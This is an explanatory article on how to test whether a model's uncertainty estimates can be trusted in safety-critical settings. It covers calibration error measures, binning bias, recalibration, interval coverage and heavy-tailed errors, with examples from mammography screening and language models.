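# Testing whether a model's uncertainty estimates can be trusted in safety-critical use

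## What an uncertainty estimate is and why it is hard to check

An uncertainty estimator is any procedure that attaches a probability, an interval or a score to a model's prediction to show how far to trust it. People and other software act on these estimates. A hospital can let a model decide the scans for which its confidence is high and pass the rest to a doctor. A self-driving car can give more weight to its other sensors when the estimated uncertainty about whether the road ahead is clear is high. Testing an estimator means finding out whether errors become rarer as stated confidence rises, and by how much, before anyone relies on it to delegate decisions.

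In Dutch breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested a different rule on more than 40,000 past exams. For each exam, an AI model estimated the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that estimate was. If the uncertainty fell below a threshold, the model's decision stood and no radiologist read the exam. Two radiologists read the rest. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and measured the results on the other half, where uncertainty fell below the threshold for 38% of exams. The hybrid rule found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists.

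One of the exams shows how such a rule can harm a patient. A 52-year-old woman had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. The first radiologist saw nothing suspicious, the second did, and arbitration led to her recall. The model gave her a malignancy score of 30, too low for recall, with an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. Under the hybrid rule, no radiologist would have looked at her scan. The model also scored two other women with cancer too low for recall, at 40 and 44, but its uncertainty was 0.86 and 0.98, so radiologists would have looked at both scans.

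A model can also refer too many cases to people. If the threshold were so strict that every exam went to the radiologists, the hospital would gain nothing from the model. In a live system, referrals can themselves cause harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to existing congestion. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they proceed more decisively, which is an improvement only if the extra decisiveness is warranted.

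When the estimate is good, the gain can be real even if the model is mediocre. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a similar referral rule on German data. On exams from two clinics that had contributed nothing to training, the model alone caught 84.6% of cancers and a single radiologist caught 87.2%. The model also raised more false alarms. Yet letting the model decide only its confident cases, and the radiologist the rest, beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points on cancers caught and by 1.0 point on healthy women correctly cleared. (The AI company Vara funded the study, and the data held only cancers that screening had found, so a cancer that everyone missed could not count against anyone.)

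### The forms an estimate takes

A probability is a claim about frequency. Of the cases given a probability of 80%, about 80% should turn out as predicted. An interval or set is a range or list of answers that should contain the true one with a stated frequency. For example, a forecast might give a 95% probability that tomorrow's high will be between 83 and 85 degrees, or a model might give a short list of diagnoses. A bare score only ranks cases. The 0.57 in the Dutch example is a bare score, not a 57% chance, and it mattered only whether it was above or below the threshold. The form of an estimate limits what a tester can check, because a bare score has no stated frequency to compare with outcomes.

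Estimators produce these numbers in quite different ways:

- An ordinary classifier gives every possible answer a score and forces the scores to sum to one, and the top score then serves as its confidence. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that a zip code reader built this way must still divide its probability among the ten digits when a bug is splattered across the page.
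- With dropout, the developer runs one network many times, each time with a random part of it switched off, and measures how much the answers scatter.
- An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. Their disagreement is the uncertainty, which fails when they all make the same mistake.
- A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how smoothly the true function varies, and its error bars typically widen with distance from the training data.
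- An evidential network outputs, in a single run, a whole distribution over the class probabilities, and a flat distribution signals little evidence. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tried two such methods on a standard image benchmark and found both worse than one plain network at picking out the images to decline.
- Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on held-out labelled data and makes each interval or set wide enough to have covered a chosen share of them.

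Some methods are specific to language models. A user can ask the model how confident it is, or show it its own answer and read off the probability it gives to the word "True". A user can also sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and count the answer as uncertain if there are many groups of similar size. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods on one model and one set of science questions. For each method, it lists the tenth of the questions with the highest uncertainty. For any two methods, only 8% to 22% of the questions on at least one list were on both. So at most one of the methods can be a good guide to which questions are the uncertain ones, and possibly none is. The paper's main objection is that these methods measure how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. A model that gives the same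 false answer twenty times out of twenty gets the lowest possible uncertainty. Consistency may still be a useful signal, but how well it tracks correctness needs to be measured for each use.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model gives each of many retinal scans an 80% chance of disease, about eight in ten of those scans come from diseased eyes. Discrimination is how well an uncertainty score separates wrong predictions from correct ones, regardless of the score's numerical scale.

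A model can have either property without the other. The Dutch dataset held 366 cancers in 41,469 exams. A model that gave every exam a 0.9% chance of cancer would be almost perfectly calibrated on it, but would not help anyone choose which exams a radiologist should see. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. The probabilities were far too high, but more often than not the model gave higher ones to the problems it went on to settle than to those it did not. Inflated probabilities are easier to repair than a poor ranking, because a developer can rescale them using held-out labelled data (recalibration), and rescaling cannot fix the ranking.

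### Chance and ignorance

Researchers also divide uncertainty by where it comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the process generating the data, because the input does not determine the outcome. A physicist who knows the law of radioactive decay still cannot predict when a given atom will decay. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited data or wrong assumptions, and could in principle be reduced. A self-driving car trained only on San Francisco's roads has epistemic uncertainty the first time it drives in snow.

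The distinction matters because the same predicted probability can reflect either kind of uncertainty. Suppose ten models in an ensemble each give a patient a 50% chance of disease. If five instead give 99% and five give 1%, the ensemble's average is still 50%, but the models have learned incompatible things, and more training data might settle which half is right. The usual calculation splits the variance of the outcome into the average variance within each model, which counts as aleatoric, and the variance between the models' predictions, which counts as epistemic. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but all of it is aleatoric in the first, and about 0.24 is epistemic in the second.

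How an estimator splits uncertainty into chance and ignorance depends on the model and its inputs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random for a model that ignores how the die left the hand but predictable for one that tracks the motion in enough detail. The same is true in much of medicine, where an extra blood test can show that what looked like chance was something the doctor hadn't measured.

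### One outcome per case

Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% chance of disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This would happen three times in ten if 70% was exactly right, and eight times in ten if the true chance was 20% and the forecast was badly wrong. The same case cannot be repeated to find out which is true. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the basic obstacle to evaluating uncertainty on real data, because each input usually comes with one observed label, which does not reveal the probabilities behind it. Accuracy is easier to check because one label is enough to mark an answer right or wrong.

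The same limit applies to training. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats each label a model learns from as a single draw. By chance, the same patients could have had different recorded outcomes, and a model trained on those could give the next patient a different probability.

With language models, it is less clear what the true probability refers to. If a model reports 80% confidence of proving a conjecture, that figure can describe a track record, in which the model is right on about 80% of the questions to which it assigns 80%. It can't describe a random event, because the conjecture is either provable or it isn't. A tester can check the track record if someone can tell which answers are right, but for long free-form answers that is often also in dispute.

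### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Weather forecasters faced this problem first, in an easier version, because they forecast every day and see the result a day later. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed scoring them by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over many forecasts, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true probability.

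Even with a proper score, a tester cannot tell how far a forecast is from the true chance. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the difficulty of the case and the second is the forecaster's error, but the tester sees only their sum. A forecaster who says 70% when the true chance is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21. One who says 60% when the true chance is 80% can expect 0.20. The second forecast is worse but gets a better score because that day was easier to predict. Comparing forecasters on the same days removes this problem, but it doesn't show how far the better one is from the true chance.

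Machine learning researchers took up the question in earnest when networks that had become much more accurate turned out to have unreliable confidences. A 2005 study had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-way choices. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a more recent 110-layer network on the same image dataset. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was right more often, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest this happens because a network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

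Overconfidence is still common but not universal. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers with 90% confidence or above. On the easier version of the test, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence but were right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was underconfident on all four types of question it used, and that newer models were not always better calibrated. Someone choosing a model for a clinic therefore can't tell from its age or general ability whether it will be overconfident or underconfident, or by how much.

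### How testers work around the missing probability

Most tests pool many predictions. Testers group predictions with similar confidence and compare that confidence with the share that were correct, or they count how often the true value fell inside the stated interval. This needs a lot of data. If 100 patients each have a 70% chance of disease, the number who are sick could easily be anywhere from about 61 to 79. Pooling can also hide large errors. Suppose a model gives a risk of 70% to every patient in a group, but half have a true risk of 50% and the other half 90%. On average 70% of the group fall ill, so the estimate looks correct even though it is off by 20 points for every patient. Checking subgroups separately, such as by age, hospital or scanner, exposes some of these errors if the testers choose the right subgroups and have enough cases in each.

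Other tests try to determine the true probability itself. Dai and colleagues generate cases from rules they wrote, so they know, for example, that a company described in one short memo has exactly a 12.3% chance of default. The drawback is that the cases are fictional. For real images, researchers can ask many people to label the same picture and use the spread of their answers as a reference. That reference depends on how many people they ask and how they phrase the question.

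Testers can also check whether the estimate is useful without knowing the true probability. They check whether wrong answers carry more uncertainty than right ones, and whether handing over the uncertain cases improves decisions, as Leibig and colleagues did. Some use a proxy task, such as checking whether uncertainty rises on a kind of input that was absent from the training data. The results of all these tests can change at a new hospital or in new weather, so testers repeat them under changed conditions.

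The remaining evidence comes from the records of systems in use, but these may lack even the one outcome each case has. A woman whom the model confidently classifies as cancer-free gets no biopsy, so if the model is wrong, the error appears in the records only when her cancer is found later.

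## Comparing stated confidence with observed accuracy

In the standard calibration check, the tester compares average confidence with accuracy in each group of cases with similar confidence, known as a bin. Suppose a model says whether each of 1,000 scans shows a disease. Its confidence is never below 50%, because there are only two answers and it picks the likelier one. The results (invented here) might look like this:

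| Confidence bin | Cases | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap in points | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 50 | 56% | 23 | 46% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 70 | 70% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–80% | 150 | 76% | 108 | 72% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 86% | 160 | 80% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 455 | 91% | 6 | 3.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 86.4% | 816 | 81.6% | | 5.8 |

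A reliability diagram plots this table with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each bin. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Here only the 60–70% bin lies above the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin. With n cases in total and nₖ of them in bin k,

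ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|.

The last column adds up to 5.8 points, so the ECE is 0.058. Comparing overall confidence with overall accuracy would give a gap of only 4.8 points, because the underconfident bin cancels part of the overconfidence in other bins.

A hospital that wants the model to decide alone whenever its confidence is above 90% should look at the last row rather than the total. At 97% confidence, 500 answers should contain 15 errors, but they contain 45, so a gap of 6 points triples the error rate. In the 70–80% bin, the same gap would raise the error rate by a quarter, from 24% to 30%, but ECE counts both gaps equally.

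Two variants give more weight to large gaps. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 10 points here. That gap comes from a bin of 50 cases, where chance alone typically moves the accuracy by about 7 points, so it could easily be noise. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap, averages the squares with the same weights and takes the square root. In the table that gives 5.9 points, close to the ECE because the gaps are similar in size. If 5% of cases were off by 60 points and the rest were perfect, the ECE would be 3 points and the RMS error 13. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) uses the squared form in its experiments because it reacts more strongly to extremely miscalibrated predictions, which tend to do more harm.

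### Calibration error from chance alone

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Its accuracy in each bin differs slightly from its confidence by chance, and ECE counts every difference as positive, so the differences don't cancel out.

The size of this effect is easy to derive. Take 1,000 cases, a model whose confidence is always near 0.9 and exactly right, and 15 bins of equal size. Each bin holds about 67 cases. The share of correct answers in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 67), or about 0.037. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the expected gap in each bin is about 0.029. Every bin has the same expected gap, so the expected ECE is also about 0.03. In general, for a calibrated model with confidence near p, n cases and B equal bins,

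expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × √(p(1 − p) × B / n).

Halving the sampling noise in expected calibration error (ECE) takes four times as many cases. The noise also depends on the model's accuracy. On 1,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model with 99% accuracy would have a measured ECE of about 0.01, and one with 70% accuracy would have about 0.045. Comparing raw ECEs therefore makes the more accurate model look better calibrated even when both are perfectly calibrated.

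Roelofs and colleagues used simulation to measure the bias in expected calibration error (ECE). They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten real image classifiers, treated those curves as the truth, and drew artificial test sets from them, so they could compare the measured error with the true one. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Detecting a true miscalibration of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases, only miscalibration above 10 points could be detected reliably. Many medical test sets have only a few hundred cases, and on those a small ECE and a moderately large one can come from equally well-calibrated models.

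### Why the number of bins matters

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides more of the errors that cancel within a bin. With a single bin, any model whose average confidence equals its accuracy would pass.

At the other extreme, every case gets its own bin, so accuracy in each bin is either 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated model with 90% confidence on every case then has a gap of 0.1 in nine bins out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth, which gives an ECE of 0.18 from noise alone.

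Roelofs and colleagues found that an intermediate number of bins worked best, and that this number grew with the size of the test set. It also depended on the model's confidences and on its true errors, which the tester doesn't know. The usual choice was 15 bins of equal width, but neural networks often give confidences close to 100% for most of their answers, so nearly all cases land in the top bin and the other bins hold too few to measure accuracy reliably. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave consistently less biased results.

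Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, worked out how the two errors trade off for two-way classification. They assume that true accuracy changes gradually with confidence, by at most L points for each point of confidence. For bins of equal width, the expected distance between measured and true calibration error is then at most

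(1 + L) / B + √(2B × ln 2 / n).

The first term is the calibration error that wide bins can hide, and the second is sampling noise. Their sum is smallest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of cases, n. This suggests about 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 20 for 8,000, though the exact number depends on L. Even with the best number of bins, the bound shrinks only with the cube root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many cases.

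### Correcting the estimate

No correction works for every possible model. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the reason as a theorem. If a model's confidence can take any value in some range, then for every estimator there is a situation in which its average result is far from the true calibration error, however large the test set. Two cases almost never have exactly the same confidence, so accuracy could jump up and down between neighbouring confidences without the tester ever seeing it. Every method must either assume that this doesn't happen or measure something slightly different. (The problem is smaller for language models that state their confidence in round numbers, because many answers then share exactly the same value.)

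**Debiased estimators** cancel the noise on average by multiplying the errors of different cases. For each of two cases in the same bin, the estimator subtracts the confidence from the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 90% confidence, this gives +0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. Chance affects the two cases independently, so the products average zero if the model is calibrated. If every confidence in the bin is 6 points too high, they average 0.06², the squared gap. Averaging over all pairs in each bin, and then over bins, estimates the squared calibration error. The result can be slightly negative, as expected for a well-calibrated model.

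Roelofs and colleagues proposed an alternative that puts the same number of predictions in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This method assumes that higher confidence never means lower accuracy. It was less biased than a debiased estimator on realistic, miscalibrated models, but more biased on perfectly calibrated ones. A tester would therefore need to know roughly how well calibrated the model is to choose between the two, though both performed better than the usual 15 equal-width bins.

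A confidence interval shows how far the estimated calibration error could be from the true value. Testers often calculate one with the bootstrap, drawing many new test sets from the original, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the estimate varies. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when the calibration error is small. The random error in the squared estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases for a miscalibrated model, but faster for a calibrated one. In the paper's simulations, bootstrap intervals for nearly calibrated models contained the true value much less often than they should have.

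Their own interval allows for both behaviours. It assumes that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, that the model uses the whole range of confidences, and that the tester adds bins at a suitable rate as the test set grows. In simulations it worked with as few as 100 cases, although it can be wide with so few.

The method used to compute a confidence interval can change whether a model appears calibrated. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other patient data, Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5 points. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3, which suggests miscalibration, while their own interval ran from 0 to 8.3, which is consistent with perfect calibration. They suggest that a provider whose interval includes zero can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. That is true, but an interval is more likely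 to include zero when the test set is small. For safety-critical use, the upper end of the interval matters more, and here it allows for an error as large as 8.3 points.

Hypothesis tests check only whether a model is perfectly calibrated. They calculate how large the measured error would usually be for a perfectly calibrated model, and reject calibration if the actual error is larger. Chatterjee and Barber's test comes from their ranking approach, which needs no bins. The tester sorts all cases by confidence, multiplies the error of each case by the error of the next, and averages the products. Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same confidence, so each pair works like a tiny bin. The expected value of this average is never above the true squared calibration error, and falls short of it by at most (V + 1) / n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total amount by which the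 model's miscalibration rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. If miscalibration changes smoothly, V is small and a few hundred cases make the shortfall negligible.

Random error still limits the ranking test. With 1,000 cases and confidences near 0.9, the formula for its large-sample version implies that it would detect a uniform error of 7 points only about half the time. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy would detect a uniform error of about 2 points just as often. This simpler comparison misses errors that cancel out. The ranking test can find them, but its error bar is much larger. A tester worried mainly about general overconfidence should run both.

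In experiments with four models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive, the ranking estimate was closer overall than binned estimates to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. Choosing the number of bins by the cube-root rule still left visible bias for two of the models at the test sizes tried, which went up to 10,000 reviews. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate on a particular test set. This doesn't contradict Futami and Fujisawa, whose result concerns how the number of bins should grow with the size of the test set and applies to the absolute rather than the squared error.

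### When a tiny change in confidence changes the score

Even a perfect measurement of ECE can be misleading. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example, restated here with patients, half of whom are ill. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives the healthy patients 49.9% and the ill ones 50.1%, its ECE jumps from zero to 0.499, because nobody given 49.9% is ill and everybody given 50.1% is. Yet the predictions have barely changed and are now more informative. With equal-width bins, the measured ECE depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even, because an even number puts a boundary at 50% and separates the two groups.

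Distance to calibration avoids this jump. It is the smallest average change to the model's probabilities that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example above, the distance is 0.001, since changing everyone's probability to 50% is enough to calibrate the model. The exact distance is difficult to find because it can depend on the inputs, not just the probabilities. For example, two models can have identical records of probabilities and outcomes while one is about 0.1 from calibration and the other no more than 0.02.

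Smooth calibration error approximates the distance to calibration, and a tester can compute it from the records alone. The tester gives each case a weight between −1 and 1 based on its stated probability, multiplies the weight by the outcome minus the probability, and averages the results, choosing the weights that make this average as large as possible. If the weights could vary freely with the probability, the largest average would be exactly the ECE. Smooth calibration error instead lets the weight change by at most 0.01 for each percentage point of probability. Patients at 49.9% and 50.1% must then get nearly the same weight, so opposite errors in the two groups almost cancel. The result is within a factor of two of the smallest distance to calibration that fits the records. Estimating it doesn't require assuming that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, because the limit on the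 weights replaces that assumption. The number of cases needed depends on the desired precision rather than on the variety of inputs. The measure does not extend well to more than two outcomes.

However, smooth calibration error gives a weaker guarantee than ECE to anyone who acts on the probabilities. Suppose a doctor treats every patient with a risk above 30%. In the example, the doctor would treat everybody, although the probabilities contain enough information to treat only the ill. This missed opportunity is reflected in the large ECE but not in the small smooth calibration error. Gopalan and Hu show that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, someone who takes a model's probabilities at face value loses at most twice the ECE compared with making the best possible use of them. Smooth calibration error gives a comparable guarantee only for restricted kinds of decisions, and that guarantee is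 often looser.

### Recalibration and the data it uses up

If a model is overconfident, a developer can often correct its probabilities without retraining it. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores for the possible answers by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence. The developer picks the temperature that gives the best predictions on held-out labelled cases, usually measured by log loss, a proper scoring rule that penalises a low probability on the true answer. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

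With two answers, a confidence of 97% corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.97 / 0.03), or 3.48. Dividing by a temperature of 1.5 gives 2.32, which converts back to 91%, the accuracy in the 90–100% bin of the table above. Applying the same temperature to the whole table lowers the ECE from 5.8 points to about 2.5. But it also lowers confidence in the 60–70% bin from 65% to 60%, further from that bin's accuracy of 70%. A single temperature can correct general overconfidence, but it can't correct a model that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another.

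Isotonic regression can correct both. It replaces each confidence with a value from the step function that best fits the outcomes without ever decreasing as confidence rises. The procedure goes through the cases in order of increasing confidence. Whenever a group has lower accuracy than the group before it, the procedure merges the two and assigns their combined accuracy to every case in the merged group. The result can fit almost any rising curve, but with few cases it also fits random variation in the outcomes.

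Sun and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, depended heavily on the method used. One network had a calibration error of 20.4 points. Temperature scaling reduced it to 5.2 (90% interval 4.3 to 6.0), a large improvement that still left the network clearly miscalibrated. Matrix scaling, which adjusts each category's score using the scores of all the others, raised the error to 38.3. It probably fitted noise, because it must fit about 10,000 parameters for 100 categories and the developers had set aside only a tenth of the training images for this.

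For the same reason, the data used to recalibrate a model cannot also validate it. Suppose the developer replaces every confidence in the table with the accuracy of its bin, which is 46%, 70%, 72%, 80% or 91%. The ECE on those 1,000 scans is then zero, as it would be for any set of outcomes. The 46% came from only 50 cases and may be several points off, but the developer can't detect that error using the same scans. In the earlier example with 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model had an ECE of 0.03 from sampling noise alone. Replacing its confidences with the observed accuracy of each bin would give it a real error of about 0.03 on new patients, even though its ECE on the original patients would be zero.

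Developers therefore usually split their labelled data into three sets, for training, recalibration and testing. Keeping the first two separate may be less important. Futami and Fujisawa recalibrated on either 100 separate cases or the full training set, and measured the gap between calibration error on the recalibration data and on test data. Using the full training set reduced the gap from 0.85 to 0.58 points on handwritten digits. On photos, it increased the gap from 1.39 to 1.97 points with ordinary training, but reduced it from 1.09 to 0.89 with a training method that adds random noise. So recalibrating on many training cases can work better than using a few new ones if the network hasn't memorised its training data. Testing still required cases that hadn't been used for training or recalibration.

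Choosing between recalibration methods requires a good measure of calibration error. For each of ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared the method with the lowest ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) to the method that was best according to curves fitted to the data. These were the same method for only three classifiers. When they replaced ordinary ECE with their own estimator, the methods matched for seven.

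*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration error by fitting a recalibration method on one part of the test data and applying it to another. The method is fitted on four fifths of the cases and applied to the remaining fifth, and this is repeated until every case has been held out once. For ordinary ECE with two outcomes, the estimator uses the method only to determine whether each probability should be raised or lowered. If the method would lower a confidence of 97%, the case counts as +0.97 when the answer is wrong and −0.03 when it is right. With 91% accuracy, the average is 0.09 × 0.97 − 0.91 × 0.03 = 0.06, which is the true gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is calibrated, the average is zero whichever direction the method picks.

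The V-ECE estimate is on average at or below the true calibration error, because a wrong direction can only lower the expected result. This holds however accuracy varies with confidence. How far the estimate falls below the true error depends on how well the recalibration method finds the errors. In tests with known true errors and roughly 900 to 10,000 cases, the median estimate was 84% of the true error for two outcomes and 72% for more than two. V-ECE can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. A high value is good evidence that a model is miscalibrated, since luck alone rarely produces one, but a low value is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because V-ECE tends to underestimate the error.

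### Calibration of frontier language models

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions with known answers. Scale Labs publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy on it. Scale Labs also asks each model to state its confidence and calculates an RMS calibration error. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an article about the benchmark, earlier models had calibration errors between 50% and 90%. Han (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two models had significantly lower errors than their predecessors.

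These figures are hard to interpret because the questions are so difficult. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of them correctly, and by March 2026 the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 38.3%. A model that always claimed 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 87 points at 2.7% accuracy and 52 points at 38.3%, and it would look perfectly calibrated on an easy test where it was right 90% of the time. Most of the range in calibration error, from 90% down to 50%, could therefore come from better answers, without any improvement in the models' ability to tell which answers are right. These results show that models have been badly overconfident on questions beyond their ability, but they don't show how overconfident a model would be on routine questions in a clinic.

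As the errors shrink, noise will also start to matter. If each bin holds 100 answers and about 30% are right, chance alone contributes an RMS error of 4 to 5 points. That is negligible next to an error of 50 points, but a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of 4 to 5 points, and a model that is truly 5 points off would have a measured error of about 7. If the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer would also be counted as overconfident.

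Figures for more recent models come from easier questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports a gap of 15.5 points between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5.6-sol's high-confidence answers. This gap is small compared with those on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model still made 17 errors per 100 answers where its stated confidence implied 1.5. A user can detect a gap of that size with a small test. Two hundred such answers should contain about 3 errors if the stated confidence is right, and about 34 at the observed accuracy.

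## Checking error bars, intervals and prediction sets

A model that predicts a number, such as a patient's blood pressure or the distance to the next car, is almost never exactly right, so a tester can't count correct answers. The simplest alternative is to measure interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the model's intervals. If fewer than 90% of true values fall inside 90% intervals, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident.

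Suppose a model predicts the blood pressure of 1,000 patients after a month on a new drug, and gives everyone a 90% interval of 12 mmHg either side of the prediction. Its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but they are three times as large for patients with kidney disease. The results (invented here) might look like this:

| Patients | Number | Standard deviation of errors | Interval given | True value inside | Interval coverage | Interval needed for 90% |
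|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without kidney disease | 800 | 5 | ±12 | 787 | 98% | ±8.2 |
| With kidney disease | 200 | 15 | ±12 | 115 | 58% | ±24.7 |
| All | 1,000 | 8.1 | ±12 | 902 | 90% | |

The overall coverage is right, but the intervals are too wide for patients whose outcomes are easy to predict and much too narrow for those whose outcomes are hard to predict. Patients with kidney disease are a fifth of the total but account for 85 of the 98 misses, so their 90% intervals miss the true value more than four times in ten.

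Coverage also doesn't account for width. A model could reach 90% coverage by giving nine patients in ten an infinitely wide interval and the tenth an empty one. The interval score adds the width of each interval to a penalty for misses. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval, where α is the allowed miss rate, so for a 90% interval it is 20 times that distance. The interval score is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better. In the example, the average score is about 39 when everyone gets ±12 and about 29 when each group gets the width it needs, but a tester who saw only the 39 wouldn't know that 29 was possible.

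### Looking at more than one level

Some models forecast a whole distribution rather than one interval. The tester can then find the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell, a calculation called the probability integral transform. If the forecasts are right, about a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of the percentile range. Too many outcomes at both ends mean the forecasts are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide.

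In the example, suppose the forecast for every patient is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.3, which gives the same 90% interval of ±12. Its 50% interval contains 59% of the outcomes, and its 99% interval contains only 96%. Checking the percentiles reveals a problem that the 90% check missed. Now suppose the model instead gave every patient the true spread of errors across all 1,000 patients. Exactly the right share of outcomes would fall in each tenth, so the forecast would pass at every level, but its 90% interval would still cover only 57% of the patients with kidney disease.

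Many models state only a standard deviation, without the shape of the distribution. There are two common ways to test it on average:

- **Scaled errors.** The tester divides each error by its stated standard deviation to get a z-score. The squares of the z-scores should average 1.
- **Variance comparison.** The tester compares the average squared error with the average stated variance (the square of the standard deviation). They should be equal.

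In the example, the squared z-scores average 1.22 overall, 0.47 for the easy patients and 4.2 for the hard ones.

Testers often compare variances separately within groups of cases. Expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) sorts cases into bins by their stated standard deviation, finds the percentage gap between stated and actual error size in each bin, and averages the gaps. It is the closest counterpart to ECE for numerical predictions. However, it would not reveal the problem in the example, because every patient has the same stated standard deviation, so the easy and hard patients would share a bin. Testers would have to group patients by kidney disease instead. They need both groupings, because a model can pass either one and fail the other.

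### When the two average tests disagree

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, applied both average tests to nine published sets of predictions about molecules and materials. A model passed if the 95% bootstrap interval around its result contained the target value. For five of the nine sets, the model passed one test and failed the other. Three of these disagreements were borderline, but the other two were clear. In one of the clear cases, errors were about 11% larger than stated according to the z-scores, but about 5% smaller according to the variance comparison, a small enough difference to pass.

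The cause was heavy tails, meaning that a few values were far larger than the rest. Suppose a model states a standard deviation of 1 for 999 cases and 100 for the last one. The average stated variance is about 11, almost all of it from the last case. If the squared errors on the other 999 cases average about 1, an error of 20 on the last case gives an average squared error of about 1.4, and an error of 150 gives about 23.5. Both errors are unremarkable for a standard deviation of 100, yet comparing the variances would make the model look seriously underconfident with the first and seriously overconfident with the second. The average squared z-score is close to 1 either way.

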